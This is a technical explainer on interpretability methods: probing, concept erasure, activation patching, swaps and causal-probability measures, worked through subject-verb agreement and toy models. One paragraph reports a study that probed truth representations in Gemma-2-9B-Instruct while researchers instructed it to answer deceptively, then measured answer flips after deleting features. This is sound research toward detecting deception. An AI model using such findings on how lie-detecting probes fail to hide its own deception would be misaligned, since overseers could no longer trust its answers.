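# Concept erasure and activation patching as evidence of what a language model relies on

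## Two ways to test whether a model relies on a concept

Concept erasure and activation patching test which information inside a language model its output depends on. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To get from the text to these probabilities, the network computes many intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent and which of them matter. In erasure, they delete one concept from the numbers and check whether the model gets worse at a task. In patching, they copy numbers from a run on one text into a run on another and check whether the second run's output changes to match the first's. The usual interpretation is that erasure shows a concept to be necessary and patching shows it to be sufficient. The two methods can give conflicting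 results for the same concept in the same model, and understanding why requires knowing exactly what each one edits.

In English, a present-tense verb agrees with its subject in number, so "The keys to the cabinet" continues with "are" and not "is", even though the noun just before the verb is singular. A model that gets such sentences right needs some way to carry the number of "keys" past "cabinet". The subject's grammatical number is a convenient concept to test because, unlike most concepts, it has exactly two values and the output that should depend on it is a choice between two words.

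### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For every word position in the text, a transformer keeps a running vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer takes the vector as it stands, computes an update and adds it on. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as

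$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the running vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector once the attention update is in. The attention part brings in information from other positions. The MLP part, a small network of its own, reworks what is already at the position. Since every step is an addition, the vector at any layer equals the starting vector for the word plus everything the layers so far have added. What one layer writes therefore stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it, and nothing stops several layers from writing the same information more than once.

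An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one word position while it processes a text. Each activation has 768 numbers in the base version of BERT, an older model that fills in blanked-out words.

In the agreement example, the grammatical number of "keys" is first encoded in the activation at "keys". The model predicts the verb at the last position, "cabinet", so attention in one or more layers has to move the information there. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) traced this movement in BERT. They found number at the subject's position in the first layer and at the verb's position in the last. In the middle layers it could be spread over several words, particularly when the sentence contained a second cue to the subject's number.

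### Readable is not the same as used

To find out whether an activation contains a concept, researchers train a probe. They run the model on a few thousand sentences, save the activation at a chosen layer and position, label each sentence singular or plural, and fit a small classifier to the saved vectors. A linear probe computes a weighted sum,

$$s = w^\top h + b$$

and answers "plural" when $s$ is positive. The weights $w$ form a vector as long as the activation itself, so they pick out a direction in the space of possible activations. If singular and plural sentences lie at different places along that direction, the probe will do well on sentences it has never met.

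An accurate probe shows that a concept can be read from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it, because the probe isn't part of the model. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may also have learned something that is only correlated with the concept or, if it is flexible enough, fitted noise. Researchers can test for fitted noise by training the same probe on random labels and checking that it fails, but this doesn't rule out that the information is left over.

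In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets, a task in which the right answer depends on the most recent bracket still open. In the harder versions, their probes could read nesting depth from the activations with a correlation of about 0.67, yet deleting the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Further experiments showed that the depth directions do take part in computing that link, so the deletion result shows only that the model can do without them at the place where the researchers deleted them.

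The result is less clear-cut in a large model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started from a probe for the truth of a statement in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into components called features, then deleted sixteen features at a time. Deleting features that had large weights in the probe and also a strong influence on the output, by a gradient estimate, flipped the model's true/false answer on 13% of statements. Deleting features that only had large probe weights flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. A researcher who ranked features by probe weight alone would have picked mostly features from the 6% group.

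A concept can also affect a model's output at layers where probes have trouble detecting it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, patching activations in the middle layers could change the count, although probes could barely read it there. In the final layers, probes read the count well but patching had no effect. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide even to which layers to examine.

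### Removal and swap

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes the remedy as causal probing, which means editing what the probe detects, letting the model continue running, and measuring the effect on its behaviour. This section covers two such edits, both of which need a way to isolate the concept's part of an activation.

Suppose the concept occupies a subspace spanned by one or more directions. Methods for finding this subspace range from reusing a probe's weights to training directly on the effect of the edit. Let $P$ be the projection onto the subspace. Then $Ph$ is the part of the activation $h$ that lies along the concept's directions, and $h - Ph$ is the rest. With a single direction $d$ of length one, $Ph = (d^\top h)\,d$, and $d^\top h$ is the activation's coordinate on the concept.

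Removal replaces the concept's part with its average:

$$h' = h - P(h - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation over many texts. A swap, which the literature also calls an interchange intervention, replaces the concept's part with the same part from a run on another input:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + P(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The base run is the one being edited, and the source run supplies the value. Multiplied out, the formula is $h_{\text{base}} - Ph_{\text{base}} + Ph_{\text{source}}$, the form that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives. It removes the base run's part and adds the source run's.

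In an invented example, a model represents grammatical number along one direction at the last position of a late layer. Plural subjects have a coordinate of 8, singular subjects have 2, and the mean is 5. Removal changes the coordinate from 8 to 5 for "The keys to the cabinet" and from 2 to 5 for "The key to the cabinet", so the two sentences no longer differ along this direction. Every other direction is left unchanged, and the remaining layers run as usual. If the model relies on this direction alone to choose between "is" and "are", its choice should stop following the subject.

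In a swap, the base is "The keys to the cabinet" and the source is "The key to the cabinet". The swap changes the coordinate from 8 to 2, the value the model itself computed for a singular subject. A model that relies on this direction should now continue the plural sentence with "is".

Some versions of the removal formula leave out the mean and subtract $Ph$ outright. In the example, this sets the coordinate to 0, which is further from the plural value than the coordinate of any singular sentence, so later layers might well treat it as strongly singular. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes the more general point that an activation of zero has no special meaning. The mean is a safer neutral value, although no ordinary sentence produces it when the concept has only two values.

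Hao and Linzen put deletion and reversal into one formula, $h' = h - \alpha Ph$, where $Ph$ is the concept's part of the representation $h$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes that part, and $\alpha = 2$ flips its sign, which reverses the concept if singular and plural sit on opposite sides of zero. On a balanced set of sentences, accuracy near 50% means that the edit erased number, and accuracy near 0% means that it reversed number. Editing every word position in BERT's eighth layer lowered verb-choice accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%. Editing only the subject's position left it at 57.5%, so the position matters as well as the subspace. The drop to 15.4% used $\alpha = 5$, though, which turns a coordinate of 3 into −12. That is close to steering, in which the experimenter chooses the strength of a push, and it is weaker evidence about ordinary processing than substituting a value the model computed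 itself.

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, applied this kind of reversal to six newer models, along one axis in a late layer of each. After "The key next to the cabinets", the reversal lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

### Necessary and sufficient

A concept is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it is enough to bring the behaviour about. Removal seems to test necessity, by checking whether subject-verb agreement breaks when grammatical number is removed. A swap seems to test sufficiency, by checking whether changing only the subject's number changes the verb. Barez and colleagues pair the edits with the terms this way, but warn that an unchanged score after removal does not prove the concept is unused, because the model may have relied on a redundant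 copy.

"Sufficient" has another use in this literature. Schiffman calls an axis sufficient if the model still performs the task when the edit keeps only $Ph$ and discards the rest of the activation. The measure was the probability that a plural prompt gets a higher plural-verb score than a singular one (chance is 0.5). It was at least 0.91 in every model when only the axis was kept, and 0.25 or less when the axis was removed. Clean erasure would give about 0.5, so what was left after the removal must have favoured the wrong verb. If the model succeeds with only the concept's part, the rest of the activation is dispensable for the task. A swap can succeed even when the rest is indispensable, because it leaves the rest in place.

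### Denoising and noising

In its general form, activation patching copies chosen activations from one run into another, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that it can go in two directions. Both directions need a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. For example, if the behaviour is predicting "are", the clean prompt could be "The keys to the cabinet" and the corrupted one "The key to the cabinet".

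In denoising, the researcher saves activations from the clean run, then runs the model on the corrupted prompt with one activation replaced by its saved clean value. If "are" comes back, that activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the researcher copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If this disrupts the prediction of "are", the activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. The claim that patching shows sufficiency therefore applies only to denoising, and even there the conclusion depends on how the model's parts combine.

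For agreement, the labels "noising" and "denoising" are partly a matter of convention, since both prompts are good English with a correct verb. Copying activations from the "key" run into the "keys" run is noising if the behaviour of interest is "are", and denoising if it is "is". The distinction matters more when the corrupted prompt is a string of random words, for which no verb is right.

The choice of prompts also determines what a patch can detect, because copying an activation changes only what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same sentence in Italian shows where the model represents the language of the text, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it processes the landmark. Patching between "The keys to the cabinet" and "The dogs in the garden" would reveal nothing about grammatical number, since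 both subjects are plural.

### Copying a whole activation or only the concept's part

Most patching experiments copy the whole activation, such as all 768 numbers in BERT's case. A swap copies only the part inside the concept's subspace. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced this partial version, called a distributed interchange intervention, which rotates the axes so that the concept lines up with a few of them, exchanges those coordinates between runs, and rotates back. Whole-activation patching is the special case of the swap formula where $P$ covers the entire space, so $h' = h_{\text{source}}$.

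Whole-activation patching and swaps isolate the concept differently. Whole-activation patching relies on the choice of prompts. If the base and source prompts differ only in the subject's number, any difference the patch carries over must come from number. Researchers can use this method to find the layer and position that hold the information, but not the directions that encode it. For a swap, the researcher has to specify the directions, so the test depends on having found the right ones.

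The two methods measure different things, though researchers often compare their results directly. Sharma and colleagues' experiments include a two-layer model trained on subject-verb agreement. A whole-activation patch restored none of the model's accuracy right after the input embedding and all of it after the second layer's attention step. The first result is informative because it shows that the subject's number had not yet reached the patched position. The full recovery was guaranteed, whereas a swap at the same place could have failed. After the last attention step, nothing outside the patched position can affect the prediction made there, so copying the entire activation reproduces the clean answer whatever the activation contains.

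Patching part of an activation can also have a larger effect than patching all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that when an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. For example, if patching the whole activation moves the model's preference for "is" over "are" by 4 units, the direction for grammatical number could contribute +6 and the rest of the activation −2. They tested movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. At the last activation before the output, copying the whole 896-dimensional vector had exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input, but copying a single direction had three times that effect. They had trained this direction to make the patched run give the source input's answer. Across many models, most of the excess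 disappeared when they instead trained the direction to reproduce the effect of replacing the input.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a swap along a learned direction can activate a pathway that stays dormant in ordinary runs. A percentage from a swap and a percentage from a whole-activation patch therefore measure different things, even at the same layer and on the same prompts.

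The mismatch is even larger when the comparison is with removal. Deleting the number subspace from an activation might leave agreement intact, while copying the whole activation from a singular run flips the verb. These results are compatible because the whole-activation patch also carries any trace of number outside the deleted subspace.

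## Theory of what removal and swapping can establish

Removal and swapping can lead to opposite conclusions even when they edit the same activations in the same run. We can see how this happens in a model small enough to work out by hand.

### One number stored twice

Let $z$ stand for the subject's grammatical number, +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The toy model stores $z$ in two places, so its activation is $h = (h_1, h_2) = (z, z)$, and its later layers compute

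$$y = 2h_1 + h_2$$

The model writes "are" when $y$ is positive and "is" when $y$ is negative. A plural subject gives $y = 2 + 1 = 3$.

Suppose a researcher knows about $h_1$ but not $h_2$. Removal replaces $h_1$ with its average over plural and singular sentences, which is 0, so $y = 0 + 1 = 1$ and the model still writes "are". A swap replaces $h_1$ with its value in a singular sentence, −1, so $y = -2 + 1 = -1$ and the model writes "is". The researcher would conclude from the removal alone that the model can do without $h_1$, and from the swap alone that $h_1$ controls the verb. Both conclusions are true, because the copy in $h_2$ is strong enough to pick the right verb when $h_1$ is zero but too weak to outweigh $h_1$ when it holds the opposite value.

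The same edits to $h_2$ don't change the verb from "are", because $y$ is 2 after removal and 1 after a swap. But $h_2$ does affect the verb, and it alone decides it when $h_1$ is zero.

To generalise, write the output as $y = wz + r$, where $w$ is the positive weight on the edited part and $r$ is whatever the rest of the activation contributes. For a plural sentence that the model gets right, $w + r$ is positive. Removal leaves $r$ and a swap leaves $r - w$, which gives three cases:

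- If $r > w$, neither edit changes the verb.
- If $0 < r < w$, only the swap changes it.
- If $r < 0$, both change it.

In this linear setting, a swap flips every verb that removal flips, because $r - w$ is always below $r$. So if a swap flips the verb but removal doesn't, the rest of the activation favours the right verb by itself, but less strongly than the edited part does.

The effect of removal also depends on what $r$ is. If $r$ is a second copy of the subject's grammatical number, it changes sign with the subject, and the model still gets both singular and plural sentences right after removal. If $r$ is a fixed preference for "are" that doesn't depend on the subject, the model writes "are" everywhere after removal, and its accuracy on a balanced set falls to 50%. Testing only plural sentences can't distinguish these two cases.

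### When only removal breaks the answer

The reverse disagreement needs a model that isn't linear. Let

$$y = s\,|h_1|$$

where $s$ is +1 or −1 and comes from somewhere else, such as a copy of the number at another word position. In ordinary sentences $h_1$ is +1 or −1, so $|h_1|$ is always 1 and $y = s$. Swapping $h_1$ from +1 to −1 changes nothing. Removing it gives $y = 0$, and the model has no preference between the verbs. Removal makes $h_1$ look indispensable, although the model never uses the difference between plural and singular in $h_1$. It uses only the size of $h_1$, which ordinary text holds constant.

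The problem is the value 0, which $h_1$ never takes in ordinary text. Substituting the mean doesn't help, because the mean of +1 and −1 is 0. Two of the other remedies that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists work better. Copying the value from another real sentence always gives +1 or −1, so it doesn't destroy the output. A constant chosen to minimise the model's loss would also avoid 0. But copying from another sentence is not removal in the sense of the previous section. If the copied value has the opposite number, it is a swap, and if it has the same number, it changes nothing.

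### AND, OR and additive gates

The two-copy model is one way for parts of a network to combine. Heimersheim and Nanda classify the possibilities using logic gates. Two components, A and B, feed a third, C, which feeds the output. In an AND gate, C works only if both A and B have their clean activations, while in an OR gate either one is enough.

If a behaviour needs both component A and component B (an AND gate), noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one does not restore it, because the other is still corrupted. If either component is enough (an OR gate), denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one does not break it. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, AND gates can arise where a later attention head depends on an earlier one, and OR gates where components work in parallel, as with backup heads that take over when another head fails.

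Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes its own amount. They built all three in a one-layer toy transformer whose two attention heads output constants. Corrupting a head sets its output to zero. With $x$ as the sum of the two heads' outputs, and ReLU as the function that turns negative numbers into zero, the gates are

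$$\text{AND: } \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) \qquad \text{OR: } 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) \qquad \text{ADDER: } \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

Both heads output 1, except that head 2 outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate. The full truth table is:

| Head 1 | Head 2 | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| corrupted | clean | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| clean | corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
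| Does noising one head change the output? | | yes | no | yes |
| Does denoising one head change the output? | | no | yes | yes |

Noising one head and denoising the other produce the same mixed state, with one head clean and one corrupted, but the two experiments compare it with different baselines. Noising compares it with the top row of the table, where both heads are clean, and denoising compares it with the row where both are corrupted. This leads to Chen and colleagues' corollary that both methods recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates. They derive it for gates that feed the output directly, because further gates in between make the effects hard to separate.

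The same corollary explains why denoising results are easy to misread. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Denoising can therefore show that a component is sufficient without showing how the information reached it.

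Chen and colleagues also looked for gates in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They labelled each connection by whether noising, denoising or both had found it, then removed one or two connections from the same gate. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The labels come from the same kind of edit as the test, so this is more a consistency check than independent proof, though the pattern could have failed to appear. OR gates almost always joined connections that did the same job, while AND gates joined connections with different jobs. ADDER gates contributed most to the output.

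A gate label also depends on which corrupted value the researcher uses and which output they measure. In the two-copy model, if the corrupted value is 0 and the output is the verb, zeroing either copy leaves "are" in place and zeroing both leaves the verbs tied, which is an OR gate. If the corrupted value is −1, the verb follows $h_1$, whatever $h_2$ holds. If the researcher measures $y$ instead of the verb, the model is an ADDER gate under either corruption, and removing $h_1$ lowers $y$ from 3 to 1. So some disagreements between removal and swapping come from recording only which verb scores higher.

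Recording a graded output doesn't remove the problem when components truly interact. In the OR gate, head 1 has an effect of 0 if head 2 is clean and 1 if head 2 is corrupted, so head 1 has no single effect. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that, in general, the quantity estimated by activation patching includes such interactions. In the GPT-2 circuit for the Mary and John task, patching either missed components whose importance depended on the state of others or overstated their importance. The paper also tests changing the estimator and the size of the patched unit as remedies, and each fails in its own predictable way.

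### Overdetermination and preemption

OR gates are an old problem in the philosophy of causation. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters, but it would have shattered even if only one of them had thrown. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability has the same problem because its experiments assume a counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. On Lewis's definition, an event $E$ causally depends on an event $C$ if $E$ would have occurred had $C$ occurred, and would not have occurred had $C$ not occurred. The shattering depends on neither throw, which suggests that neither child broke the bottle.

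Philosophers call this overdetermination: several causes are present at once and each is enough. In preemption, one cause gets there first and blocks the other. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's rock reaches the same spot, so the bottle would have broken even without Suzy. Lewis had held that dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation, and counted $C$ as a cause of $E$ if a chain of dependences linked them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* says that doubts about preemption later led him to revise his theory fairly radically. In the version that Mueller describes, a cause may influence how or when an event happens, as well as whether it happens. This is similar to the advice to record $y$ and not only the verb, since removing $h_1$ in the two-copy model leaves the verb unchanged but lowers the model's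 confidence in it.

Mueller thinks graded measures only partly solve the problem. If two neurons can each bring a third close to its maximum activation, deleting one of them barely changes the third's activation, however precisely researchers measure it. Researchers also tend to set a threshold and keep only components whose effect exceeds it, which turns a graded measure back into a yes-or-no one.

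The two kinds of redundancy, preemption and overdetermination, require different searches. In preemption, deleting the active cause makes the backup start to have an effect, so a second round of deletions will find it. In overdetermination, no single deletion has an effect, so researchers have to test components in sets, and GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads, already has 10,296 pairs of heads. Mueller suggests testing both halves of Lewis's definition instead, which takes less compute. This means ablating a component where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is inactive. An effect in either test is enough to count the component as a cause.

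Researchers disagree about how often this matters in practice. In 2024, Mueller knew of documented preemption in language models but no clear case of simultaneous overdetermination, and expected most parallel causes to add up, each with a measurable share. Chen and colleagues found that ADDER gates contribute most, which fits that expectation. Barez and colleagues are more pessimistic, and hold that redundant pathways often make strict necessity and sufficiency unattainable.

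Mueller wrote mainly about single components and left open how far the argument applies to erasing a concept from a representation. The two-copy model suggests a partial answer. Removing both $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $y = 0$, so redundancy within the edited activation is harmless as long as the edit removes every copy. The result can be misleading when copies remain, either because the method missed them or because they are at another word position.

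Dependence can also fail to pass along a chain. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, the nesting-depth directions in Sharma and colleagues' bracket-matching transformers affect an attention link that the answer depends on, but the model does not need them. Showing that a concept affects some component, and that the component affects the output, therefore does not show that the output depends on the concept.

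### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

So far we have treated "necessary" and "sufficient" as all-or-nothing, but real models are right on some sentences and wrong on others. In logic, saying that $x$ is sufficient for $y$ is the same as saying that $y$ is necessary for $x$. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that this equivalence breaks down once probabilities are involved. The obvious measure of sufficiency is $P(y \mid x)$, the share of plural-subject sentences on which the model writes "are". The obvious measure of necessity is $P(x \mid y)$, the share of "are" sentences that have plural subjects. In general, neither determines the other. Both measure only how often $x$ and $y$ occur together, as a probe does, and not what would happen under an edit.

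The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave definitions that do. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, state them for a cause $X$ and an effect $Y$ that are each either true or false. Write $x$ and $y$ for "true", $x'$ and $y'$ for "false", and $Y_x$ for the value $Y$ would have if someone set $X$ to $x$. Then

$$PN = P(Y_{x'} = y' \mid x, y)$$

$$PS = P(Y_x = y \mid x', y')$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is how often the effect would not have occurred without the cause, among cases where both occurred. Courts consider this when a patient has fallen ill after an exposure. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is how often adding the cause would have produced the effect, among cases where neither occurred.

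For subject-verb agreement, let $X$ be the number stored at the edited site, with plural as "true", and let $Y$ be whether the model writes "are". Take an invented set of 50 plural and 50 singular sentences, all of which the model gets right. The researcher swaps singular values into the plural sentences, and 45 of the 50 lose their "are", so PN is 0.9. Swapping plural values into the singular sentences turns 30 of the 50 to "are", so PS is 0.6. A third quantity, PNS, is the share of all sentences whose verb follows the edit both ways. Tian and Pearl give the relation

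$$PNS = P(x,y)\,PN + P(x',y')\,PS$$

which here comes to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

Swaps in the two directions therefore estimate both the probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency, though swaps are commonly associated with sufficiency alone. The same swap can measure either one, depending on how the question is worded. Inserting a singular value to turn "are" into "is" measures both how necessary plural is for "are" and how sufficient singular is for "is".

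Doctors can't give the same patient both treatments at once, so most of Tian and Pearl's paper derives bounds from group averages. If a model produces "are" in 80% of sentences with the plural value and 30% with the singular value, those averages place PNS between 0.5 and 0.7. PNS is exactly 0.5, the difference between the two rates, if no sentence gets "are" with the singular value but not with the plural one. An interpretability researcher can run each sentence with both values and count how many get "are" only with the plural one. Papers that report only an average shift give up this advantage.

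*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that an average shift after patching shows only that intervening on the patched component is enough to change the behaviour. It says that necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, and that such a claim must state what else stays fixed. Paired runs supply the particular input, but the researcher still chooses what stays fixed, and that choice can change the answer. In the two-copy model, for example, the probability of necessity (PN) of $h_2$ is 0 while $h_1$ is intact and 1 once $h_1$ is set to zero.

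PN also requires specifying an alternative value, the $x'$ in the formula. A swap supplies a real one, such as singular instead of plural. Removal sets the concept to neither value, so it estimates necessity relative to having no value. For $h_1$ in the two-copy model, PN is 1 relative to −1 and 0 relative to "no value". In the model with $|h_1|$, these two results are reversed. Removal has no natural counterpart for sufficiency, because PS starts from cases where the cause has its alternative value, and no ordinary sentence has a subject without a number.

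In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of alternative matters when editing a model's input text. They asked language models for a decision and the factors behind it, changed one factor at a time, and counted how often the decision changed. In a comparison on two Claude models, the models' top-ranked factor had a necessity score of 0.615 when the researchers replaced it with a very different value and 0.531 when they blanked it out. In a task where models rated how risky a prompt was, the score was 0.311 when they replaced the top-ranked risk with a similar one and 0.706 when they used a contrasting one. Ranking the factors by necessity also agreed only loosely with ranking them by sufficiency, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.35 in one task and between 0.38 and 0.87 in the other.

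### Erasure without a variable for the concept

Pearl's probabilities measure how often an output changes, but not whether it changes in the way a hypothesis predicts. To check that, researchers can use causal abstraction, a framework that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) develop for interpretability in *Causal Abstraction*. The researcher writes down a small high-level model, with a few variables and the rules that connect them, then compares the effects of interventions on the network with the effects of matching interventions on the high-level model.

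In a high-level model for a swap, the text might determine the subject's number, which in turn determines the verb. If the base is "The keys to the cabinet" and the source is "The key to the cabinet", the swap sets the number to singular, and the model predicts that the verb changes from "are" to "is". If the source is "The dogs in the garden", the number stays plural and the model predicts no change. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the high-level model's prediction.

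Geiger and colleagues need a different high-level model for erasure. It has a variable for the input $x$, a variable for the output, and a variable $Z$ that is 1 if the researcher has erased the concept and 0 otherwise. The rule for the output is

$$F(x, Z) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{A}_C(x) & \text{if } Z = 1 \text{ and } \mathcal{A}_C \text{ covers } x \\ \mathcal{L}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

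where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the network's normal output and $\mathcal{A}_C$ is the degraded behaviour that the researcher expects without the concept $C$. Erasing "dog" from an image-captioning network, for example, should give wrong captions for pictures of dogs and leave all other captions alone.

This model has no variable that takes the values singular and plural. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation tests whether a model uses a concept, but not how. For example, suppose a direction distinguishes subjects that take "am", "is" and "are", and removing it ruins the choice of verb. The network might use the direction to tell all three apart, or it might use it only to separate "are" from the other two and find the person of the subject elsewhere. Swaps can distinguish these possibilities, because there is a predicted verb for each of the six ways of changing one value into another.

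The toy models show that erasure can mislead about whether a network uses a concept. With $y = s|h_1|$, erasing $h_1$ ruins the output, as the high-level model requires, even though the network doesn't use the grammatical number that $h_1$ encodes. With $y = 2h_1 + h_2$, erasing $h_1$ leaves the verbs intact even though the network uses it. Strictly, erasure tests whether the network can do without what the edit removed. Drawing a conclusion about the concept requires assuming that the edit removed all of the concept and nothing else.

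### A theorem on patching and ablation

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, turns the disagreement into a theorem. The setting is a network that adds several contributions into its residual stream. Khemais calls each one a carrier, and it consists of a fixed direction times a coefficient that depends on the input. Let $\alpha_i(x)$ be carrier $i$'s coefficient on input $x$, and let $\beta_i$ be how strongly its direction moves the final score, whose sign is the decision. Then, for any pair of inputs that call for opposite signs:

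- Patching carrier $i$ from the source run into the base run moves the score by $\beta_i\,(\alpha_i(\text{source}) - \alpha_i(\text{base}))$.
- Ablating carrier $i$ in the base run moves the score by $-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(\text{base})$.

Patching measures a contrast between two inputs, while ablation measures an absolute level on one of them. Neither quantity bounds the other. The proof assumes that the carriers combine additively, that deleting one leaves everything else unchanged, and that the score is a linear function of the result.

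Khemais constructs a case in which every patch flips the decision and no ablation does. There are two carriers, both with $\beta = 1$, and each has a coefficient of −0.5 on the base input and 1 on the source input. The base score is therefore −1 and the source score is 2. Patching one carrier adds 1.5 to the base score, raising it to 0.5, which flips the decision. Ablating one carrier adds only 0.5, raising the score to −0.5, so the decision stays the same.

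Ablation in the theorem sets the coefficient to zero, but concept removal can instead replace a coordinate with its mean, which has a different effect. In the previous section's invented example, plural subjects had a coordinate of 8, singular subjects had 2, and the mean was 5. With $\beta = 1$, swapping a plural subject's coordinate for a singular one changes the score by −6, deleting it changes the score by −8, and replacing it with the mean changes the score by −3. For a concept with two equally common values, mean removal always changes a linear score by exactly half as much as a swap does, so some of the disagreement between the two methods would exist even in a network with no redundancy.

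The theorem concerns edits to a network's weights, whereas concept removal edits activations. Khemais shows that this makes no difference for a single component. Projecting a direction out of the component's output weights gives the same downstream values as projecting it out of the component's activation during the run. In five trained networks, the scores from the two methods differed by less than 0.00001. The disagreement comes from the difference between copying and deleting.

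To test the theorem, Khemais trained small transformers on a lookup task. The network sees a list of keys and values, then a marker and one more token. The marker shows whether that token is the key to look up or a scrambled version that the network must unscramble first. In one trained network, a search found a single site, the output of the first layer's MLP, where a patch could switch between the two formats. Patching it changed the answer in 85% of cases. Ablating the weights that feed the same site left 57% of answers correct, and nearly all the errors came from looking up the scrambled token without unscrambling it. The two edits disagree less sharply here than in the constructed case, because the ablation also caused many errors, and the result covers only one site in one network.

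The median patch also moved the score 1.043 times the distance from base to source, slightly overshooting the source value. Khemais takes this as a sign of redundancy, but the additive formulas don't support that interpretation. In the two-carrier construction, each patch covers only 1.5 of the 3 units between base and source, and more equal carriers would make each share smaller. Within the additive model, a patch can overshoot only if something else in the network shifts the score in the opposite direction.

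The assumption that deletion leaves everything else unchanged fails in real transformers whenever the deleted component is an attention head, because the MLP in the same layer takes the head's output as input and computes something different without it. Khemais measured this interaction for 39 combinations of deleted components across the five networks. The additive model tended to predict the edited network's answers less accurately when the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A cutoff below which the predictions seemed reliable in the first 14 combinations did not hold in the other 25.

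## Experiments that remove the concept

The first method researchers used in removal experiments deleted much more than the concept. When a later team repeated one of these experiments with more precise edits, one measured effect shrank from 87 percentage points to 7. A removal result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the edit works.

### Three removal methods

The three most common methods all delete parts of an activation along fixed directions, but they differ in how they choose those directions. An invented example shows the consequences. As before, let $z$ be +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. Let $u$ be something unrelated, such as the length of the sentence, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The activation mixes the two:

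$$h = (h_1, h_2) = (z + u,\; u)$$

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to read the concept from the activations.
2. Delete the direction of the probe's weights from every activation. The probe now gives every activation the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations.
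4. Repeat until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common value.

In the example, the first probe can read $z$ perfectly by computing $h_1 - h_2$. Deleting that direction leaves $(u + z/2,\; u + z/2)$. The first probe then fails, but both coordinates are still higher on average for plural subjects, so a second probe can read number from their sum. Deleting the direction of the sum leaves $(0, 0)$, which removes $u$ along with grammatical number.

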